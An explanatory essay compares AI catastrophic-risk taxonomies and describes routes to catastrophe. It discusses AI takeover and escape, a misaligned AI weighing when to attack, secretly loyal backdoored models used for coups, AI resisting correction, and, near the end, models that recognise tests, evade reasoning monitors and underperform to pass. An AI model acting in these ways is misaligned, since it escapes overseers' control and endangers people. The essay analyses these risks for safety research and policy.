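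### Dividing by source

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the dangers by where they come from:

- malicious use, in which people set out to cause harm
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or countries to take risks
- organisational risks, such as accidents and leaks at a developer
- rogue AIs, which people can't control

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" groups the risks by source into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, but doesn't claim that this list is complete. It proposes different remedies for each source, such as restricted access and legal liability for malicious use, or international coordination for the AI race.

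Several of these sources can contribute to a single disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate malicious use with a biotechnology company that releases a powerful model to approved researchers. Somebody leaks it, and extremists who have failed for years to engineer a virus succeed with its help. The leak is an organisational failure, and if the company had hurried the release to beat a competitor, the race would have contributed too. A fault tree would join the leak and the extremists with an AND, because stopping either would prevent this disaster. Someone who treated the four sources as rival explanations would miss some of the chances to stop it.

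Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also divides risks into four areas. Misuse is when a user tells an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment is when the system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend. A mistake is when the system causes harm without realising it, as when it overloads a power line that needs repair. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

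Shah and colleagues drew these boundaries to group dangers with similar remedies, and they say the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". As an example of overlap, they describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. A coup by the head of an AI company, using the company's own model, would fall outside all four areas as the plan defines them. It isn't misuse or misalignment, because the developer wants it to happen. It isn't a mistake, and it isn't structural, because stopping one person would prevent it. A shorter definition of misuse in the same plan drops the condition about the developer's wishes and would include the coup. Hendrycks and colleagues count governments and companies using AI to entrench their power as malicious use.

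The rest of the plan deals with only two of the four areas. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe harm from them much less likely. They set structural risks aside because each one tends to need its own remedy, often new laws or institutions that a developer can't create. This is a sensible division of labour for a company. Shah and colleagues still call structural risks "a much bigger category", so leaving them out of the plan isn't a judgement that they are small.

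### Dividing by timing and agency

An older scheme, Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), sorts dangerous systems into a grid of eight boxes. The two rows show whether a system became dangerous before or after deployment. The four columns show the cause: a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or the system's changes to itself. An AI model that an army trains as a weapon belongs in the first column, in the row for systems dangerous before deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk correspond closely to the columns.

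Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy's grid isn't exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. The flash crash, for example, is hard to place because the grid sorts individual AI systems, and each trading algorithm may have been harmless by itself. The column for surroundings could perhaps hold the crash, since it takes miscellaneous cases, but it would then be serving as an "other" category.

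The flash crash has a clearer place in Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's grid. According to Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the grid sorts global catastrophes by how advanced the AI is (narrow, young or mature) and by who is acting (humans, AI, the two in relation to each other, many agents or nobody). This makes 15 boxes. The flash crash would go under many agents, though it was far too small to be a global catastrophe. The five boxes for narrow AI matter most to Ana, because anything in them could happen without a superintelligence. The grid doesn't prove that those boxes contain anything, but an analyst who finds one empty knows where to look for missing scenarios.

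### Collecting everyone's lists

Slattery and colleagues instead collected risks that others had already listed. They searched databases, asked experts for suggestions, and copied out the risks named in the 74 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents. By March 2026 there were 1,725 entries. Many documents list the same risks, so there are fewer distinct risks than entries.

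Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, with 24 subdomains. They also sorted the entries by cause, using a scheme adapted from Yampolskiy's that records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment.

The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20. Combining them fills many gaps, but the collection still omits any danger that no author thought of. Two of the 74 documents, about 3%, discuss the welfare of AI systems. If some other danger also had a 3% chance of appearing in each document, independently of the rest, the chance that all 74 would miss it is 0.97⁷⁴, or about 10%. If there were 20 such dangers, we should expect two to be missing. The real number is probably higher, because authors read one another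 and overlook the same things.

The causal scheme has an "Other" option for each question. On the question of who caused the harm, Slattery and colleagues chose "Other" for 21% of the entries they sorted, either because humans and AI caused it together or because the document was unclear. The option holds risks that somebody has named but that are hard to classify. It differs from the residual category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed for reactors, which is for scenarios nobody has identified, because the database only includes risks that somebody has named.

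The entries have no probabilities or estimates of severity, so counting them doesn't show which dangers are greatest. For example, 62% concern harm after deployment and 13% harm before it, but these shares reflect what authors write about and don't show that a model in training is fairly safe. Slattery and colleagues warn that the focus on deployed systems may hide threats from development.

### One war in three schemes

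Suppose two rival countries are racing to put AI in charge of their drone fleets. Each installs software it hasn't finished testing, because it fears the other will deploy first. A sensor fails, one fleet fires, the other fires back automatically, and the war kills almost everyone before any leader can stop it.

In Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, this war is intentional omnicide by states, because states gave the orders to kill, even if nobody wanted the war. They describe a very similar scenario, in which governments program red lines into their drones and no leader wants to look weak by relaxing them. If the war had killed 500 million people rather than everyone, it would have fallen outside their taxonomy, which covers only omnicide.

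Hendrycks and colleagues would put such a conflict under the AI race, however many people it killed. They call it a "flash war", after the flash crash, and they think automatic retaliation is a realistic worry. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind to block cyberattacks automatically, and some suggested it might one day strike back without human involvement. Their other sources of risk also appear in the story, since rushing out untested software is an organisational failure.

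The definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* would split the war into at least three parts. The race would fall under "competitive dynamics", the drones under weapons and mass harm, and the exchange of fire under "multi-agent risks". Each label suggests a different remedy, such as a treaty to slow the race, a ban on some weapons, or joint tests of how rival systems react to each other. Someone who knew only one label might think of only one remedy. Adding the probabilities under all three labels would count the same war three times.

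### Adding causes

Several researchers have tried to get around this by describing each danger in more detail. Chin replaces the single label with seven dimensions:

- whether anybody intends the harm
- whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing
- whether humans, AI or both are acting
- whether one agent is involved or many
- whether the causes follow one another in a line or feed back on themselves
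- whether the harm reaches people outside the activity
- whether the harm comes directly from AI or from a later consequence of it

Six of these questions have two possible answers and one has three, which makes 192 combinations. Chin examines six risks and says that neither the list of risks nor the list of dimensions is meant to be complete.

One of the six is a race to develop AI that ends in war. Chin classes it as unintentional, while Critch and Tsimerman class almost the same war as intentional. Both labels are defensible, because Chin's fits the decision to join the race, which nobody makes in order to have a war, and Critch and Tsimerman's fits the order for the fleets to fire. Some of Chin's other labels are harder to defend. For example, Chin marks biological weapons as harming mainly the people involved in the activity, although an engineered pandemic would mostly kill people who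 had nothing to do with it.

Chin also draws a pathway for each risk, from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a biological design tool. An attacker uses the tool to design a pathogen, which they must then produce and release. A safeguard can go at any of these steps. The pathway to war is vaguer. Its hazard is a tense relationship between countries, which almost any event could turn into a conflict, and most of the remedies are diplomatic. Chin puts no probabilities on any of the pathways.

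Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did similar work inside one category, loss of control. They found that writers disagree on what it means, including whether it requires superintelligence or just a sufficiently capable machine, and whether people could regain control afterwards. They proposed three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. The lowest covers events that are easy to contain, and the highest covers events as severe and permanent as extinction. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain.

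They also argue that people could lose control of a system through a malfunction, even with the alignment problem solved. In Shah and colleagues' plan, that would count as a mistake rather than misalignment, so "loss of control" in one taxonomy doesn't match any single area in the other.

### Borrowing from reactors

Other researchers have adapted the reactor methods of Rasmussen's team to AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues reviewed these attempts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) and discussed them at a workshop with 22 experts. Their co-author Anna Katariina Wisakanto helped develop a method in which assessors examine a system's abilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings let it do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, as in an event tree, and backward from harms to the system, as in a fault tree. They then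 give each risk a range instead of a single probability, because they have no records of failed parts from which to calculate one.

Another co-author, Malcolm Murray, worked on a method that starts with how often an attack happens without AI. Experts break the attack into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each. As a made-up example, suppose ten groups a year attack a power grid, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding at each of three steps. If the steps are independent, we expect 10 × 0.2³ = 0.08 successful attacks a year, or one every 12 or 13 years. If AI doubles the number of groups and raises each chance to 30%, the figure becomes 20 × 0.3³ = 0.54, nearly seven times as high.

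But a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the steps aren't independent. In the extreme case, a group that gets through the first step always gets through the rest. There would then be 10 × 0.2 = 2 successful attacks a year without AI and 20 × 0.3 = 6 with it. Both numbers are far higher than if the steps were independent, but AI only triples the number of successful attacks.

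Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence. Estimating the connections between quantities is laborious, since ten quantities form 45 pairs. A Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events depend on which, can include these connections. But a standard network can't contain loops, such as an arms race in which each country's build-up drives the other's.

Jackson and colleagues' more basic worry is that analysts have to choose a few scenarios from a very large number, so the total they calculate is probably a lower bound on the risk. That total is good enough for comparing two safeguards, but a low total doesn't show that a system is safe.

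There is also no good way to check the estimates. Insurers can test a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce, so some teams have asked language models for estimates instead. These have sometimes matched human estimates fairly well, but using them means relying partly on AI to estimate how dangerous AI is.

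### AI, nuclear and pathogen lists compared

Reactor safety and AI risk analysis differ even in what they are trying to prevent. Reactor analysts can agree on core damage as their top event. For AI, Chin has in mind something like several million deaths, while a 2025 California law covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

| | AI | Nuclear reactors | Nuclear war | Pathogens |
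|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top event | Varies, from 50 deaths to nearly everyone's | Core damage or release of radioactivity | Nuclear attack or war | Outbreak, escape or attack |
| Unit listed | Motives, sources or kinds of harm | Sequences of failures | Combinations of causes | Organisms, families of organisms or outcomes of experiments |
| Data available | Tests, incident reports and expert opinion | Records of failed parts, over 20,000 reactor-years and a few meltdowns | Two bombings and some near misses | Many natural outbreaks, few escapes and attacks |
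| Treatment of intent | Often the main dividing rule | The 1975 study left sabotage out of its total | Usually the main dividing rule | Separates deliberate outbreaks from accidental and natural ones |
| Place for unknowns | Broad types, such as diffusion of responsibility | An argument that anything missing is small | Usually none | Disease X, and research rules that cover unlisted agents |
| How a new hazard gets added | Somebody publishes it, and others may copy it | Analysts revise the trees, often after an accident | Researchers find an old incident or a new effect | Officials review the lists on a schedule or after an event |

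The most important difference between AI and reactors is that an AI takeover, a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot, and a war between drone fleets have no physical step in common. Rasmussen's team could work backward from one such step, the melting of the fuel, but nobody can cover AI catastrophes that way. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that engineers can specify how a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that are hard to list in advance. AI systems also change much faster than reactors, so even a good list goes out of date.

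Intent is prominent in AI risk taxonomies because people can use an AI system as a weapon, and the system may also act on its own goals. A nuclear reactor has no goals, so risk analysts can treat sabotage as a separate problem.

The shortage of data may persist as the field matures. Analysts of nuclear war are still short of data after decades of work, and AI catastrophes may be no easier to study, since each one would be rare and different from the last. More experience will give researchers better figures for ordinary failures and small attacks, which happen often enough to count, but probably not a reliable rate for extinction.

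Records of smaller AI incidents are poor because the field is young. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and that near misses with AI are poorly documented. Companies and governments could fix both problems by agreeing on what to report. Agreeing on terms would also help, but the field may not do so just by getting older. Stix and colleagues found that aviation, defence and nuclear power, all much older fields, use "loss of control" in several senses, sometimes within one industry.

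AI also has no established equivalent of the select agent list for microbes, where a new entry creates a duty. The nearest thing is the European Union's code of practice, which names four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Chin's scenario of a race that ends in war entered the MIT collection in December 2025, but its inclusion doesn't require developers to do anything.

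## Routes to catastrophe that stay open when one AI scenario is prevented

In the standard story of AI takeover, which Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, a research group builds an AI with general abilities, and the AI improves until it is superintelligent, escapes from its makers, and takes over the world. People who find this likely usually rely on two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good goals. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, are useful for very different goals. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips kills people so that nobody can turn it off, then uses their bodies as material for paperclips.

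The story has five premises:

- Somebody builds a superintelligence.
- Its goals are not the ones its makers intended.
- It seeks power over people in order to achieve those goals.
- It becomes strong enough, on its own, to defeat everyone else.
- It does this too suddenly for people to stop it.

Preventing the standard story means making at least one of these premises false, which blocks only the routes that depend on that premise. Most other routes could still happen if several of them were false.

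| Route | Premises it can do without | What does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Major strategic advantage | Superintelligence, and the strength to defeat everyone | A misaligned AI that can kill millions but not win |
| Accumulative risk | A single superintelligent system, and a sudden takeover | Many smaller harms from many systems |
| Gradual disempowerment | An AI that seeks power, and a sudden takeover | Competition that replaces people with machines |
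| Seizure of power | An AI with unintended goals | A few people whom AI obeys |
| Misuse | An AI with unintended goals, and any takeover | People who want to kill |
| War | All five | Governments |

### Catastrophe without world domination

Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead big enough to give a system complete world domination. Sotala's 2018 blog post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* adds *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to cause a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people.

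Sotala thinks a system with this lesser advantage could need only a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and would not have to beat people at everything. How good an AI has to be at one of them depends on the world's defences. It might not need superhuman ability, since a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal can already start a world war.

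An AI might not have to escape on its own. A company could put one in charge of its business because its competitors have done so. A criminal or someone who believes AIs deserve freedom could release one. An AI that is officially only an adviser could also end up making every decision, if its advice had always been right and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

An AI might start a fight that it expects to lose. It could instead cooperate until it was strong enough to win, which would lead to the standard catastrophe, but Sotala argues that waiting is also risky if other AIs exist. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success if it acts today and a 60% chance if it can prepare for another year, but there is a 95% chance that a rival will act during that year and shut it out. Waiting then gives it a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance, so it does better to act today, even though it will almost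 certainly fail and may kill a great many people in the attempt.

This reply works only if there are several misaligned AIs of roughly equal capability, which the standard scenario does not require. A lone AI could still attack too early by misjudging its chances, as human plotters often do.

### Slow collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the standard scenario *decisive* because one abrupt event settles humanity's future. She contrasts this with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

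Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices. None of this is an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people don't believe what their governments tell them. Countries busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

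To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a major shock hits the world once every ten years and that a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering from each one. Over a century, the chance of permanent collapse is about 1%. If years of smaller harms raise the risk per shock to 1 in 20, the chance over a century rises to about 40%, even though the shocks are no bigger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies worldwide. Interconnection explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from COVID-19 within a few years. Her case is therefore stronger for catastrophe than for existential catastrophe, and she allows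 for a weaker version of her claim that covers only the former.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin discusses a group of scenarios called "decay", which includes failing infrastructure, mass unemployment and the loss of shared truth. Martin rates decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has no obvious path to an existential catastrophe except through the spread of cheap, very destructive weapons. Martin acknowledges that these ratings are first impressions.

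Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh acknowledges the complexity and argues that governments should build systems to watch for warning signs. That is good advice, but she concedes that such systems still need a lot of development. Until they exist, it will be hard to tell whether society is approaching a threshold or going through a temporary bad period.

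### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require anything to collapse. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, soldiers, officials and artists. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a company that needs staff has to pay them.

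If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that second reason disappears. Companies that keep employing people lose to competitors that use AI instead. The state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and needs its citizens less, and citizens lose the power to strike. AI produces more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Eventually people can't influence what happens to them, and might be unable to secure even food and shelter. Chin models the same pathway with one central event, the displacement of human labour, and places most of the safeguards after it, such as ensuring that people without jobs can still meet their basic needs.

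No AI has to seek power or betray anyone for this outcome to occur, and each one can do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent it.

Mass unemployment would probably provoke resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions people would use to push back, such as elections, courts and armies, are themselves under pressure. Relieving the pressure on one institution can also shift it to another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies heavily and shares out the money, people keep an income but depend on the state for it, so it matters even more that the state continues to serve them.

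*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) develops the objection by arguing that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, models only feedback that makes things worse, and so describes a society that slides into disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have organised, resisted and changed how they used new technologies. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

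The criticism is fair about organised resistance but slightly too harsh on Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulative risk zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, and in one of her feedback loops citizens resist surveillance, although the government responds by increasing it.

Jedlička warns that the expectation of superintelligence could cause severe social conflict before anyone has built it, a break Jedlička calls a *social singularity*. Similarly, if enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Resistance might therefore prevent a slow loss of power but lead to conflict instead.

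### People who seize power with obedient AI

Rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire on crowds, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy running. A coup can fail because a few commanders won't join it.

People in armies and governments can refuse to help someone seize power, but AI could remove this protection if it replaced them with systems that obey one person. That person could be the head of an AI company rather than a head of state. They could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and then use it to help build its successors, each of which would inherit the loyalty. If the army later bought one of these models to control its drones, the drones would obey the company head. Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a particular signal appears, so hidden instructions are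 technically possible. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack the other side's weapons or design new ones.

In this scenario the AI is aligned, at least with whoever gives it orders. It would have to surpass leading experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, but it would not need to do so in nearly every field, so a ban on superintelligence might leave this route open.

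Martin considers global totalitarianism severe but not very plausible, partly because totalitarian states are rare. A modest increase in authoritarian government seems likelier, and people can recover from that. But totalitarian states have probably been rare, and have eventually fallen, in part because they needed the cooperation of the people they ruled. Their history is therefore poor evidence about a regime that doesn't need that cooperation. The objection is stronger against the early steps, since generals have good reason to distrust weapons they don't fully control. They may accept them anyway if they think an enemy is about to deploy something similar.

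### Misuse and war

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) says people argue too much about whether an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would go rogue. He thinks the basic danger is the power it would give anyone who used it, and that many people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether.

Nielsen's main example is a cult member who asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, passes between people without symptoms and evades vaccines, and then for help making it. Such people exist. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its members were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. Aum killed far fewer because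 its attacks were badly executed, and a superintelligent adviser could correct that.

Nielsen argues that training one developer's model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because other developers will draw the line elsewhere and people can remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen cost only a few hundred dollars.

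Nielsen takes more seriously the argument that society will protect itself as it usually does. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen DNA orders, police can watch dangerous groups, and superintelligence can help all of them. This approach has worked for thousands of inventions. Nielsen expects it to work for AI in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up if abilities jump. Even experts can fail to foresee such a jump. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

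Leahy's mistake shows that a discovery can surprise experts, but not that society can't adapt afterwards. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons since then, helped by the scarcity of uranium and plutonium. So the dispute depends largely on whether some cheap weapon exists that needs no scarce ingredient and is much easier to use than to defend against. Bostrom calls this possibility the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Nobody knows of such a weapon that could end humanity.

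Martin considers war the biggest threat that doesn't involve an AI takeover, rating it high in severity and moderate in plausibility. New technologies have often done their worst damage in wars. AI could make war more likely if it speeds up the invention of weapons, if automated systems controlling weapons miscalculate, or if governments come to believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else for good. In Martin's example, the United States and China are already in an AI arms race when China invades Taiwan, and drone swarms, engineered diseases and new nuclear weapons make the resulting war worse than an ordinary nuclear war.

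Nuclear-armed governments have avoided fighting each other for decades because both sides would lose, but that restraint depends on each side believing that it will still be reasonably safe next year. A government that expects its rival to have unbeatable weapons soon may decide that war now is less bad than surrender later. Martin's argument requires only that the stakes seem high, so the rival's weapons don't have to exist. Two countries could therefore destroy each other over a superintelligence that neither ever builds. Ana's ban would remove this motive only if each government trusted the other to obey it.

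### Does superintelligence outweigh everything else?

Many people who know about all these routes still rank takeover by a superintelligence far above them. They argue first that killing everyone is hard. Terrorists with a mediocre model might cause a terrible epidemic, but some people would survive in remote places or by luck. To help somebody exterminate humanity, an AI would have to be far better than human experts at designing pathogens and getting around defences.

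An AI capable enough to help a terrorist cause human extinction could also act by itself, so the outcome would depend on its goals. If its makers had failed to align it, it would take over whether or not a terrorist asked it for help, and efforts to stop terrorists would have been wasted. Aligned AIs could instead refuse the terrorist's request and help the police find him. Alignment would therefore already matter more than misuse by the time misuse could cause extinction.

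The same reasoning applies to slower harms. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, one of a set of short answers for newcomers, appears alongside an answer about unemployment that uses this reasoning. A superintelligence able to outcompete many of us for work might also be able to kill us all, so the writers focus on that danger. They don't dismiss the other problems, and they say people will have to prevent misuse as well as solve alignment. Their claim is about priorities and doesn't justify ignoring other risks.

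The argument is a good one as a claim about extinction. It correctly implies that a safeguard against terrorists is of little use in a world that a misaligned superintelligence is about to take over. But it assumes that AI will gain the ability to help kill everyone at the same time as the ability to act independently. General-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks at once, which supports the assumption. Specialised tools count against it, because a program that designs viruses could become superhuman at that one task without being able to act independently. Sotala's concept of crucial capabilities raises the same doubt.

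The half of the argument that assumes alignment succeeds is also weaker than it looks, because "aligned" can mean that an AI follows its users' instructions or that it has good values of its own. An AI with good values would refuse to help a terrorist, but one that follows instructions would help whoever controlled it, whether that was a government fighting terrorism or a dictator. If making AI follow instructions turns out to be easy, the outcome depends on human goals, and misuse becomes the main problem.

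The argument concerns extinction and doesn't apply to several of the other routes. The premature attack Sotala describes could kill a hundred million people and leave everyone else alive. Governments already have the weapons for a catastrophic war. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe without killing everybody, and loyal drones would be enough to start one. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes comes from many ordinary systems.

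The argument is stronger against gradual disempowerment. AI that can replace people in nearly every job is close to superintelligence by definition, and the companies that build it would probably soon build superintelligence too. A takeover might then happen before gradual disempowerment was complete. But anyone who wanted to stop at that level would still have to deal with gradual disempowerment, and a ban on superintelligence would do little about it unless the ban also limited how far AI replaced people in the economy and government.

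Wars and epidemics that come before superintelligence could make a takeover more likely. Sotala points out that a catastrophe short of extinction could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to cooperate, which could make the failure of another out-of-control AI project even worse. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. So a person who cares only about superintelligence still has a reason to prevent lesser disasters.

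### Remedies that reduce several dangers

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking a necessary step on one pathway is little evidence about the overall risk until somebody has examined the other pathways and the weaknesses they share. One shared weakness is competition. A company in a race may skip the tests that would reveal a misaligned model, or neglect the security that keeps a model away from terrorists. An army in a race puts drones in the field before anybody knows how they will react to an enemy's drones or whom they will obey. Competition between employers drives gradual disempowerment, even where no single employer wants that result.

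Weak institutions similarly affect many scenarios. A regulator that can't inspect an AI laboratory will miss hidden goals, secret loyalties and stolen models. A government that its citizens don't trust will struggle to manage an epidemic, a blackout or a shortage of jobs.

Suppose there are four independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one happening is 18.5%. Removing one danger lowers this to 14.3%. A treaty that slows the race and cuts the chance of each danger from 5% to 4% lowers it to 15.1%, which is almost as good, without eliminating any of the dangers. A remedy that removes one danger but doubles the chance of another raises the total to 18.8%, slightly worse than doing nothing.

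Some technical safeguards also work against more than one danger. Testing a model for hidden aims could reveal a goal nobody intended or a loyalty the company's head put there on purpose. Good security makes it harder for a model to escape and for a criminal to steal it. Requiring a human officer to approve every attack makes both a flash war and a robot coup more difficult.

But the overlap is limited, because tests for hidden loyalty help only if the person giving the orders isn't also running the tests, so outsiders must be able to run them. A company with excellent internal testing may be well protected against a misaligned model but have no protection against its own chief executive.

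### Remedies that trade one danger for another

The clearest trade-off concerns obedience. An AI that does exactly what its user wants will never take over for reasons of its own, as in the standard scenario, but it will also never refuse a tyrant's order. Developers could instead give an AI values that it would keep no matter who was in command. It might then refuse to join a coup, just as current models refuse to help build a bomb. But if the developers got those values slightly wrong, or if people later changed their minds, a powerful AI might resist correction, which would bring back the misalignment problem.

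Developers could aim for an AI that generally accepts correction but won't help anyone seize power illegally. That would reduce the risk of both an AI takeover and a human power grab. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as illegal in a crisis, and whoever controls the training could remove the restriction.

Nielsen thinks alignment work has a further drawback. The methods that make a model safe and useful also attract customers, which speeds up progress towards dangerous abilities. Other developers can then reuse the methods to build models less carefully and at lower cost. He doesn't show that this drawback outweighs the benefit, and a world that built equally powerful models without alignment research could easily be worse. But his point counts against treating alignment as a complete solution.

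Centralised development raises a similar problem. If one international project built all the most advanced AI, companies and countries would have nobody to race against, and fewer people could steal or misuse the result. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central controls for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation rules. However, whoever ran the project would have exclusive access to the most powerful technology, which would put them in a nearly ideal position to stage a coup. Forethought proposes the opposite, with data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries and many parties able to use the best AI. That makes a coup harder, but it leaves more places from which a model could leak and more users who might be terrorists.

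Kasirzadeh combines the two approaches by pairing central oversight of the most advanced AI development with many separate bodies that watch for accumulating harms in particular industries. This would work best if the central body could inspect and stop projects but didn't run one itself, because without its own AI it would be less able to seize power.

Surveillance presents the same kind of choice, because if a few people with an AI could make a pandemic virus, governments would have a real reason to watch everybody closely. Martin describes a case of totalitarianism in which such surveillance starts for good reasons and never ends. Martin concludes that no single strategy is enough and that the remedies for different dangers can seem contradictory.

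Some people take the trade-off to the uncomfortable conclusion that a coup could look like an improvement. Suppose a takeover by a misaligned AI would destroy all the value of humanity's future, a human dictatorship would destroy a tenth of it, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20%. The expected loss is then 20% of that value. If a dictator could end the race and remove the danger from AI completely, the loss would be 10% for certain.

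That result depends on the coup making AI safe. If the coup cut the chance of an AI takeover only to 15%, the expected loss would be 0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 10% = 23.5%, which is worse than no coup. To break even, it would have to cut the chance to about 11%. The coup might well raise the chance instead, because rival countries would probably keep racing, and because anyone planning a coup would first have to get rid of the people who might object, including those who check what the AI is doing.

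## What passing tests for listed AI dangers shows about unlisted ones

Many of these remedies depend on developers testing their models and acting on the results. The largest developers explain how they will do this in safety frameworks, which consist mostly of conditional claims. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then have strong enough safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it could help an expert create a new agent as dangerous as smallpox. OpenAI must then stop developing it until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

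Each rule combines a claim that a model this capable makes an attack more likely with a promise about what the company will do. Neither part covers a model below the threshold. Anyone who concludes that a model is safe because it hasn't reached the threshold is denying the antecedent, as Ana did. The test supports only the conclusion that this model probably can't give this kind of help.

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of scarce, world-leading specialists to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that could cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. If Anthropic is right, such a team still has to recruit one of these specialists, of whom there are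 perhaps a few hundred.

The judgement doesn't cover help with known weapons, which falls under the lower threshold. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached that threshold. The judgement also doesn't cover a government laboratory that already employs such specialists and uses the model to work faster, or whether the model could hack a power grid. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

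### How far to trust a pass

Even for a listed danger, a pass is only a judgement. OpenAI treats one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and equip them with tools. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

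Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that performs worse when it recognises a test might pass despite having the dangerous ability being tested.

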